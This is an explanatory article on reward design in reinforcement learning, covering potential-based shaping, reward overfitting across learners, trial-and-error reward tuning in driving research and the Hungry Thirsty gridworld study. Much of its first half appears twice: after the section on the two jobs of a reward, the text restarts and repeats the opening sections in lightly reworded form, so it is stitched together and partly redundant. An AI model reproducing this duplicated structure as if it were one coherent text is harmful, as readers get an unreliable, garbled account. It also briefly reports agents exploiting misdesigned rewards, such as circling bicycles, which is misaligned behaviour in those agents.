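# Learning rewards from human feedback instead of writing them by hand, and making them work for more than one learner

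## Reward functions, learners and what it means for a reward to suit only one of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program receives a number, the reward, after each action, and an algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used it to train game players and robots, and more recently to refine large language models after their initial training on text. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), engineers usually hand-write the rule that produces the rewards and revise it after each round of training, partly to speed up learning and partly to bring the behaviour closer to what they intended. The alternative is to ask people to judge examples of behaviour and fit the rule to their judgements. Either way, a rule that produces good behaviour with one learning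 algorithm may not do so with another.

### The basic terms, on a track with five positions

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of university lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a toy problem with all the standard parts. A bicycle is on a track with five positions, and position 5 is the goal. The *state* is the bicycle's position, and the *actions* are riding forward and riding back. The *reward function* gives −1 for each move among positions 1 to 4 and 100 for the move that reaches the goal, where the ride ends. A *policy* is the rule the agent (here, the rider) uses to choose an action in each state, such as "always ride forward" or "flip a coin", and training changes this rule.

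The *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. A rider who goes straight from position 1 to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97, and a rider who turns back once along the way wastes two moves and ends with 95. Many problems also use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight. With γ = 0.5 it keeps about 0.1%, so an agent trained that way largely ignores rewards more than a few steps away. Formally, γ is part of the problem, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that in practice people choose it to make learning work, so it makes sense to count it as one of the learner's settings. A *learner* here means a learning algorithm together with its settings, its neural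 network if it has one, and its starting point.

Two more quantities come up constantly. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy π:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The *advantage* of an action is how much better that action is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), where Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

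Here s′ is the state that follows, and Q is the expected return from taking action a once and following π afterwards. For the bicycle, with no discounting and the policy "always ride forward", the value of position 3 is −1 + 100 = 99. Riding back from there gives a reward of −1 and leaves the bicycle at position 2, whose value is 98, so Q for riding back is 97. Its advantage is −2 because the bicycle makes two extra moves at −1 each.

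### Why designers do not just reward success

Suppose we care only whether the bicycle reaches the goal, not how long the ride takes. The measure of success, or *task metric*, is then 1 for a ride that reaches the goal and 0 for any other. The learner may train on a different reward. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), the task objective scores a complete run and is not used in training, while the agent maximises a separate reward designed to make the search easier.

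Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives two reasons not to train on the metric itself. An agent that has not yet received a nonzero reward has nothing to learn from, so it acts more or less at random until it finds one. And when a reward comes after a long run of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. The time to reach the first reward grows quickly with the length of the track. A rider who flips a coin at every move, and stays put when backing into the end of the track, needs 20 moves on average to get from position 1 to position 5. On a track with 50 positions, the average is 2,450 moves, while a rider who knows the way needs 49. A track with only two actions is also about the easiest kind of environment to explore.

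A reward that only marks success is often easy to state accurately but hard to learn from. Giving feedback at every step makes learning easier, but the reward is then harder to get right. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes roughly this trade-off. Designers mostly accept the risk of getting the reward wrong and add intermediate rewards, a practice known as *reward shaping*. In the textbook version, which Bahrpeyma describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added guidance, but is evaluated on R alone. However, Knox observes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that most reinforcement learning problems in practice have only one reward function, with the shaping already mixed in.

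The bicycle shows how this goes wrong. Adding 3 to the reward for every forward move among the first four positions makes a forward move worth +2, while a backward move is still worth −1, so a rider who shuttles between two positions gains 1 on every round trip. Arriving would end these gains, so the best policy under the new reward is never to arrive. Klassen's numbers simplify a real case. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle, which earned reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away, rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

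Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let the added reward be the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the track, Klassen sets the potentials to 0, 3, 6 and 9 for positions 1 to 4, and 9 for the goal. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3, and a round trip loses 2 overall, as it did before shaping.

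The general argument is short, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives it in a few lines. Add up the shaping rewards along any run from s₀ to s_T. Each potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so everything in the middle cancels:

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state's potential does not depend on the policy. The final state's term approaches zero as a discounted run gets longer, provided the potentials are bounded. In runs that end, that term could favour one ending over another, so *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, but without discounting only differences in potential matter, so subtracting 9 from every potential meets this requirement. The remaining term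 is the same for all policies, so the best policy stays the best. Shaping also leaves every advantage unchanged, because it lowers both Q and V in a state by Φ(s) for any policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless further assumptions are made about the environment. Ad hoc shaping, where a designer adds a bonus because it seems helpful, is therefore not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Knox's rule of thumb is to treat shaping as unsafe if nobody has tried to show that it is safe.

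The guarantee holds only for a potential that stays fixed during training, and it concerns which policy is best, not how fast a learner finds it. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives shaping rewards from Φ makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ built into its initial estimates of Q. The ideal Φ would be the value function of the best policy, but anyone who had that would already have solved the problem. How much a rougher guess helps depends on how the learner uses it.

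### Reward overfitting

Training runs are finite, and many of them stop well short of the best policy. Two rewards that agree perfectly about the best policy can then leave the same learner in quite different places, and can swap ranks when the learner changes. Booth and colleagues define *reward overfitting* by results for this reason. Their unit is a "learning context", meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment without its reward function. Let D be the whole range of contexts of interest and D₁ the one or few on which somebody tuned the reward. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse than r₁ on D₁ but better across D:

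E[M(τ) | r₁, D₁] > E[M(τ) | r₂, D₁]

E[M(τ) | r₁, D] < E[M(τ) | r₂, D]

Here τ is a run of behaviour, M(τ) is its score on the task metric, and the expectation is over runs by policies trained on the given reward in the learning contexts. The definition is modelled on the usual one for overfitting in machine learning, with reward functions in place of hypotheses and learning contexts in place of training and test data.

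Suppose a designer tuned reward A on learner 1, but we are interested in three equally weighted learners in the same environment.

| Task metric score (invented) | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 90 | 20 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Reward B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

Reward A scores higher than reward B with learner 1, by 90 to 70, but B scores higher on average across learners, by 65 to 46.7. A is therefore overfit to learner 1. A designer who tested only learner 1 would have discarded B, with no reason to suspect a mistake.

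Whether A counts as overfit depends on the range of learners considered and the weight each gets. If learner 1 accounted for more than about 65% of the weight, A would have the higher average and would no longer count as overfit. Someone who will only ever use learner 1 loses nothing by choosing A. Overfitting becomes a problem when the reward is used with other learners, for instance when a researcher tunes a reward on one algorithm and then uses it to show that the algorithm beats its rivals. The definition doesn't address whether a reward describes the task correctly. A reward with the right best policy can still be overfit, even if it uses potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy but doesn't guarantee what a learner achieves in the time it has. A reward that does badly with every learner is bad but not overfit.

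The experiments by Booth and colleagues involve thousands of candidate rewards instead of two. With that many, it is easier to rank all the rewards under each learner and check whether the rankings agree. Kendall's rank correlation measures this agreement. It takes the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Booth and colleagues use a variant called tau-b, which corrects for ties.

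### The two jobs of a reward

A reward should sometimes suit a particular learner. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) separates two roles that one reward function usually has to fill. Evaluation states what the designer wants, and guidance helps an agent with particular limits achieve it. The paper defines the best reward for guidance as the one that makes the agent score highest on the designer's own objective, so the best choice depends on the agent, the environment and the objective together.

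The reward that best guides an agent can differ greatly from the designer's goal, as an experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows. A simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. In one version, the bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 600. The researchers then searched for a better reward and found one that put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the bird had not tried recently from its current square. With that reward, the bird ate about 7,450 worms per 100,000 steps. An agent that could keep track of where it had already looked ate about 11,530.

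This reward mostly values novelty, which makes it an absurd statement of what the designer wanted but excellent guidance for a forgetful bird. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. A special reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, because it could then reach food from anywhere in the grid and a plain reward for eating was already optimal. A heavy novelty bonus would presumably have made such a bird perform worse by giving it a reason to wander.

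Reward overfitting happens when someone tunes a reward to guide a learner and then treats it as good for learners in general. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to specify the true problem and once as a setting of the learner, and Knox gives much the same advice. I think of this as bookkeeping, but it prevents a change of learner from changing the task without anyone noticing.

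## Reward functions, learners and what it means for a reward to suit only one of them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program's behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and more recently to refine large language models after their initial training on text. According to *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), engineers usually hand-write the rule that produces the rewards and revise it after each round of training, partly to speed up learning and partly to bring the behaviour closer to what they intended. The alternative is to ask people to judge examples of behaviour and fit the rule to their judgements. Either way, a rule that produces good behaviour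 with one learning algorithm may not do so with another.

### The basic terms, on a track with five positions

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of university lecture slides, includes a toy problem with all the standard parts. A bicycle is on a track with five positions, and position 5 is the goal. The bicycle's position is the *state*, and riding forward and riding back are the *actions*. The *reward function* gives −1 for each move among positions 1 to 4 and 100 for the move that reaches the goal, where the ride ends. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule the agent (here, the rider) uses to choose an action in each state. "Always ride forward" is a policy, and so is "flip a coin".

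The *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. A rider who goes straight from position 1 to the goal has a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97, and a rider who turns back once along the way wastes two moves and ends with 95. Many problems also use a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight when γ = 0.99, but only about 0.1% when γ = 0.5, so at the lower value rewards more than a few steps away hardly count. Formally, γ is part of the problem, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that in practice people choose it to make learning work. It therefore makes sense to count γ among the learner's settings. A *learner* here means a learning algorithm together with its settings, its neural network if it has one, and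 its starting point.

Two more quantities come up constantly. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy π:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The *advantage* of an action is how much better that action is than what the policy would achieve on average from the same state:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), where Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

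Here s′ is the next state, and Q is the expected return from taking action a once and following π afterwards. For example, suppose the bicycle is at position 3, there is no discounting, and the policy is "always ride forward". The value of position 3 is −1 + 100 = 99. Riding back gives a reward of −1 and leaves the bicycle at position 2, whose value is 98, so Q for riding back is 97. Its advantage is 97 − 99 = −2, because the bicycle makes two extra moves with a reward of −1 each.

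### Why designers do not just reward success

Suppose a bicycle ride succeeds if it reaches the goal, however long it takes. The *task metric*, which measures success, is then 1 for a ride that reaches the goal and 0 for any other. It need not be the reward that the learner trains on. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), the task objective scores a complete run and plays no part in training, while the agent maximises a separate reward that someone has designed to make the search easier.

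Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives two reasons not to train on the metric itself. An agent that has not yet received a nonzero reward has nothing to learn from, so it acts more or less at random until it finds one. When a reward does come after a long run of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it. The wait for a first reward also grows quickly with the length of the track. A rider who flips a coin at every move, and stays put when backing into the end of the track, needs 20 moves on average to get from position 1 to position 5. On a track with 50 positions, getting from one end to the other takes 2,450 moves on average, against 49 for a rider who knows the way. Few exploration problems are easier than a track with two actions.

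A reward that only marks success is often easy to state accurately but hard to learn from, while one that gives feedback at every step is easier to learn from but harder to get right. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes roughly this trade-off. Designers mostly accept the risk of getting the reward wrong and add intermediate rewards, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the textbook version, in which the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F the added guidance, but is evaluated on R alone. However, Knox observes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that most reinforcement learning problems in practice have only one reward function, with the shaping already mixed in.

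The bicycle example shows how this goes wrong. If we add 3 to the reward for every forward move among the first four positions, a forward move earns +2 and a backward move still earns −1, so a rider who shuttles between two positions gains 1 on every round trip. Arriving would end these gains, so the best policy under the new reward is never to arrive. Klassen's example simplifies a real case. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that their simulated bicycle, which was rewarded for driving towards the goal and not penalised for driving away, rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

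Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and let the added reward be the change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the track, Klassen sets the potentials to 0, 3, 6 and 9 for positions 1 to 4, and 9 for the goal. A forward move still gains 3, but a backward move now loses 3, so a round trip reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before shaping.

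The general argument is short, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives it in a few lines. Add up the shaping rewards along any run from s₀ to s_T. Each potential along the way enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in a state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, so everything in the middle cancels:

G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state does not depend on the policy. The term for the final state approaches zero as a discounted run gets longer, provided the potentials are bounded. In runs that end, this term could favour one ending over another, which is why *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires a potential of zero in every terminal state. (Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, but without discounting only differences in potential matter, so subtracting 9 from every potential meets the requirement.)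 The remaining term is the same for all policies, so the best policy stays the best. Shaping also leaves advantages unchanged, because it lowers both Q and V in a state by Φ(s) for any policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. Ad hoc shaping, where a designer adds a bonus because it seems helpful, is therefore not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Knox considers shaping unsafe if nobody has tried to establish that it is safe.

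The guarantee assumes that the potential stays fixed during training, and it covers which policy is best but not how fast a learner finds it. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards from Φ makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ built into its initial estimates of Q. The shaping therefore acts as a head start. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, but finding that would already solve the problem, and how much a rougher guess helps depends on how the learner uses it.

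### Reward overfitting

Training runs are finite, and many of them stop well short of the best policy. Two rewards that agree perfectly about the best policy can then leave the same learner in quite different places, and can swap ranks when the learner changes. Booth and colleagues accordingly define *reward overfitting* by results. Their unit is a "learning context", meaning an algorithm, its settings and an environment without its reward function. Let D be the whole range of contexts of interest and D₁ the one or few on which somebody tuned the reward. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if some other reward r₂ does worse than r₁ on D₁ but better across D:

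E[M(τ) | r₁, D₁] > E[M(τ) | r₂, D₁]

E[M(τ) | r₁, D] < E[M(τ) | r₂, D]

Here τ is a run of behaviour, M(τ) is its score on the task metric, and the expectation is over runs by the policies produced by training on the given reward in the given contexts. This is the usual machine-learning definition of overfitting, with reward functions in place of hypotheses and learning contexts in place of training and test data.

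As an example with invented scores, suppose a designer tuned reward A on learner 1, and we are interested in three equally weighted learners in the same environment.

| Task metric score (invented) | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 90 | 20 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Reward B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

Reward A scores higher than reward B with learner 1, 90 to 70, but B has the higher average across learners, 65 to 46.7. So A is overfit to learner 1. A designer who ran only learner 1 would have discarded B and had no reason to suspect that A was overfit.

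Whether the label applies to A depends on the range of learners and how they are weighted. If learner 1 accounted for more than about 65% of the weight, A would have the higher average and the label would no longer apply. Someone who will only ever use learner 1 loses nothing by choosing A. Problems arise when someone uses the reward with another learner, for instance when a researcher tunes a reward on one algorithm and then uses it to show that this algorithm outperforms others.

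A reward whose best policy is the right one for the task can still be overfit to one learner. This includes rewards with potential-based shaping, which preserves the best policy but doesn't guarantee how well a learner will do in the time it has. A reward that does badly with every learner is not overfit, because an overfit reward works well for at least one.

With thousands of candidate rewards instead of two, as in the experiments by Booth and colleagues, it is easier to rank all the rewards under each learner and check whether the rankings agree. Kendall's rank correlation measures this agreement as the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Booth and colleagues use a variant, tau-b, that corrects for ties.

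### The two jobs of a reward

A reward should sometimes suit a particular learner. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) separate two roles that one reward function usually has to fill. Evaluation states what the designer wants, and guidance helps an agent with particular limits achieve it. They define the best reward for guidance as the one that makes the agent score highest on the designer's own objective, so it depends on the agent, the environment and the objective together.

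*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how much a reward that guides a learner well can differ from the designer's goal. A simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, and the designer wants it to eat as many as possible. In one version, the bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 600. The researchers then searched for a better reward and found one that put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on taking actions the bird had not tried recently from its current square. With that reward, the bird ate about 7,450 worms per 100,000 steps. An agent that could keep track of where it had already looked ate about 11,530.

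Most of this reward is a bonus for novelty, so it badly misstates what the designer wanted, but it guides a forgetful bird very well. In another version, the bird could see the worm but plan only a limited number of moves ahead. A special reward stopped helping once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach food from anywhere in the grid, because a plain reward for eating was then already optimal. A heavy novelty bonus would presumably have made such a bird perform worse by giving it a reason to wander.

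Tailoring a reward to a learner does harm when people then treat that reward as good for learners in general or as the definition of the task. Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to specify the true problem and once as a setting of the learner, and Knox gives much the same advice. This is mostly record-keeping, but it prevents a change of learner from changing the task unnoticed.

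It also assumes that someone can write down the true problem. That is easy for worms eaten or goals reached. But people can often recognise considerate driving or a helpful answer without being able to give a formula for it, and reward learning relies on that ability. In the version that Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) study, a labeler compares two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour, and says which is better. Researchers collect many such answers and fit a reward model to them, usually a neural network. To do this, they assume a particular relationship between a person's hidden reward function and the choices that person makes. A learner then trains on the reward model as it would on a handwritten reward.

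Nobody in this procedure has to adjust the reward until one training run comes out well, which removes the most obvious way for a reward to become tied to one learner. But the segments come from a policy, and labelers can only judge what that policy does.

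## What happens when experts write rewards by trial and error

People who write a reward by hand usually write a candidate, pick an algorithm, train an agent and watch what it does. If they dislike the behaviour, they change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year, and 22 of them had refined their most recent one this way. Eighteen had judged the reward by watching an agent that had finished training. Thirteen had changed the reward to improve an agent whose performance had levelled off at a poor standard. Fifteen had started with someone else's reward, presumably written for another learner.

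Researchers also reuse rewards without adjusting them. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that most research in the field reports results on established benchmarks with predefined rewards, which means many researchers never have to write one. If a benchmark's designer tuned its reward on one algorithm, everyone who uses the benchmark is using a reward tuned on that algorithm.

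### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten closely, mostly by corresponding with their authors. For eight publications, the researchers described how they had arrived at their reward, and all had used trial and error. They began with a weighted sum of a few measurements, such as speed, progress and collisions, and adjusted the weights or the measurements until the algorithm learned to drive acceptably.

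Knox and colleagues suspected that trial and error overfits a reward to the conditions it was tested in. The designer tests the reward with one algorithm and one length of training, then typically trains for longer once the reward is final. In 2021 the researchers knew of no research that had measured this effect, but they could check what the finished rewards favoured.

They compared a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. They could calculate undiscounted returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. Knox illustrates the problem with a simple reward of +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. Four steps followed by a crash add up to 3, while staying parked gets 0.

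A reward can put these drives in the right order and still permit dangerous driving. Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it beats staying parked. Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash under each of the nine rewards before parking became the better choice. Even the strictest reward would favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

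The published cars did not behave in obviously catastrophic ways, perhaps because their designers saw such behaviour during tuning and adjusted the reward to prevent it. But tuning only fixes behaviour that the tested learner discovers. A learner that optimises poorly can still drive decently with a reward that favours crashing over parking, but a more capable learner might drive worse with the same reward.

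### Thousands of rewards in one gridworld

Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a small gridworld that takes little compute, because testing whether rewards carry over between learners requires many training runs. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced it in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves between squares. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only if it is not thirsty, and eating stops hunger for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. A run lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

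Water has no value in itself under this metric. The agent still has to go back and forth between food and water, because it cannot eat when thirsty. A reward in the experiments consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and ignores where the agent is. These are the ones that matter most below:

| Reward | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry | Neither |
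|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain task metric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of 5,196 at γ = 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good with DDQN, bad with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Participant 25's reward | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Best reward in Singh and colleagues | −0.05 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the first experiment, Booth and colleagues built rewards by choosing each number from nine values between −1 and 1, then removed those that obviously favoured standing at the water, which left 5,196. They trained agents on each reward by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q values and after every step moves one estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. They varied the discount factor (0.99, 0.8 and 0.5) and the learning rate (0.05 and 0.25), and trained ten agents for 2,000 runs in each case.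 A reward's score was the task metric added up over the whole of training, so it reflected how quickly the agent learned as well as how good its final policy was.

The rankings of the 5,196 rewards hardly agreed. Kendall's tau-b was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. Between the two learning rates it was 0.11. Leaving ties aside, two learners put about 56% of pairs of rewards in the same order at a correlation of 0.12 and 52% at 0.04, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

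Some rewards reversed in rank when γ changed. The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], with the numbers in the order of the table, averaged about 13,000 at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged about 99,000 at γ = 0.99 but 10,000 at γ = 0.5. Booth and colleagues based each average on 1,000 further runs to check that the largest differences were not luck.

With the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] and γ = 0.5, an agent that starves is following the best policy, so the failure has little to do with learning. For a rough calculation, suppose the food is five steps from the water. An agent that never drinks gets −0.05 at every step, which adds up to −0.1 after discounting. An agent that drinks and then walks to the food gets −0.1 for the drink and −0.1 for each step, or about −0.2 after discounting. The meals are worth about 1 to an agent that is ready to eat, but discounting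 divides that by 64, to about 0.02. Drinking therefore yields about −0.18, which is worse than the −0.1 for never drinking.

So part of the disagreement between discount factors comes from a change in which policy is best. The learning-rate comparison avoids this problem because α affects only how the agent learns, but the correlation there was only 0.11. Random variation probably lowers all these figures somewhat, because each score averages ten runs, and two batches of ten runs with the same learner would not rank 5,196 rewards identically. It would help to know how closely two such batches agree.

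One reward did carry over well between discount factors. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for each setting with the top three from another setting, again with 1,000 runs each. The setting's own best reward won clearly in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions involved [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], the best reward at γ = 0.99. It averaged about 98,000 at γ = 0.99, 107,000 at γ = 0.8 and 101,000 at γ = 0.5, matching or beating the rewards that had ranked first at the two lower values. But at the higher learning rate it averaged about 54,000, compared with 77,000 for that setting's best reward.

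That reward is the plain task metric multiplied by 0.55, with a penalty of 0.05 subtracted at every step. In a run of 200 steps the penalty always totals 10, so the undiscounted return ranks policies exactly as the metric does. The penalty may help the agent explore. If the initial estimates are close to zero and ordinary steps bring a negative reward, actions the agent has not tried look better than those it has. Singh and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result in their own experiment.

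### Changing the algorithm

Booth and colleagues then compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN replaces the table of Q values with a network. A2C and PPO train one network to choose actions directly and another to estimate values, and PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy. Training one agent with these methods took 3 to 11 minutes, so they used 107 rewards instead of 5,196. Experts had written all 107 during the study described below, and the policy that earned the most under each reward was the correct one, at least in the easier layouts.

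PPO and A2C, the two most similar algorithms, ranked the rewards most alike, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation between PPO and Q-learning was 0.13, and the other four pairs were between −0.08 and −0.01. With only 107 rewards, unrelated rankings would often produce correlations as far from zero as 0.13, so the experiment cannot distinguish weak agreement from none. It does rule out the strong agreement one would want before moving a reward from one algorithm to another.

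The most striking case was the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. Over 5,000 training runs of 200 steps each, DDQN agents given this reward averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, or about 46 per run. A2C agents averaged 107, or about one every 47 runs. A likely reason for the low A2C result is that the reward gives 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty, which an agent can collect indefinitely by drinking.

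Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large, and some of it was luck. In 30 further runs with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The difference is still ninefold and statistically clear, and these averages are a better guide to its size than the original pair.

The plain task metric, which simply rewards the agent for not being hungry, was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. None of the experts' adjustments improved on it for these algorithms. All four algorithms can learn from the plain metric in Hungry Thirsty, but designers would have a better reason to add intermediate rewards in a task where success is much rarer.

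The gridworld is also only one environment, as Booth and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments show that reward overfitting can happen and that it was common there. It is still unknown how common it is in robotics or driving, and the near-zero correlations may not be typical.

### Thirty experts at work

For the second half of the study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people from four American research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. All had done research with reinforcement learning or taken a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and could train as many agents as time allowed. The researchers told them plainly that the agent should eat as much as possible. The first 12 participants worked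 on a 6 × 6 grid but struggled, and the remaining 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

Participants tried about four rewards on average. All but one added something to the plain metric, although none of the algorithms needed these additions. Half of the participants explained at least one change by pointing to a specific mistake in the previous reward. Others were more casual, such as Participant 28, who reasoned about three of the four numbers and then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to the last.

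To look for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward that a participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant's final choice as overfit if a discarded reward beat it by at least 20,000 with any of the three algorithms, a margin of four steps without hunger per run. Of the 22 participants who had tried more than one reward and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. Participant 20, for example, discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

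This test is weaker than the formal definition of overfitting, which also requires the reward to beat its rival with the learner used to tune it. The researchers excluded each participant's own algorithm and settings, so they checked only whether the reward did worse than its rival with other learners. Some participants may have chosen rewards that were bad for every learner, including their own.

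The test was also hard to pass. If someone has tried four rewards and the three algorithms rank them independently, the chance that the final choice is best with all three is 1 in 64, however carefully the person chose. The 20,000 margin makes the test more lenient, but we should still expect a high failure rate if algorithms disagree about rewards as much as they did in the computational experiments. The 68% is therefore mostly further evidence of that disagreement, and weaker evidence about how experts tune.

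Participants also had no reason to avoid overfitting their reward to one learner. The ten best entries earned a bonus of 10 dollars, and the researchers judged each entry with the algorithm and settings that the participant had submitted, so tailoring the reward to that algorithm could improve a participant's chances.

### Why the agent stays at the water

The other main finding does not depend on a learning algorithm. For each of the 12 possible placements of food and water, Booth and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy directly from the participant's reward and discount factor, then checked whether an agent following it ate as much as one following the policy computed from the plain metric. In the easier layouts, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 passed when food and water were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53%) had therefore submitted a reward that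 described the wrong task in at least some layouts. The calculation used each participant's own discount factor, so a low γ may have caused some of these failures.

Booth and colleagues trace most of the outright mistakes to a habit that they heard from 83% of participants as they talked through their choices. People considered the four situations one at a time, judged how good each was, and assigned numbers to match. An agent maximises the sum of those numbers over a whole run, and only 30% of participants said anything that took this into account. (Earlier work had found the same short-sighted approach in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.)

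Participant 25, for example, gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, which seemed best, and −1 for being both, which seemed worst. They considered thirst worse than hunger, so they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink, even though each number looks reasonable.

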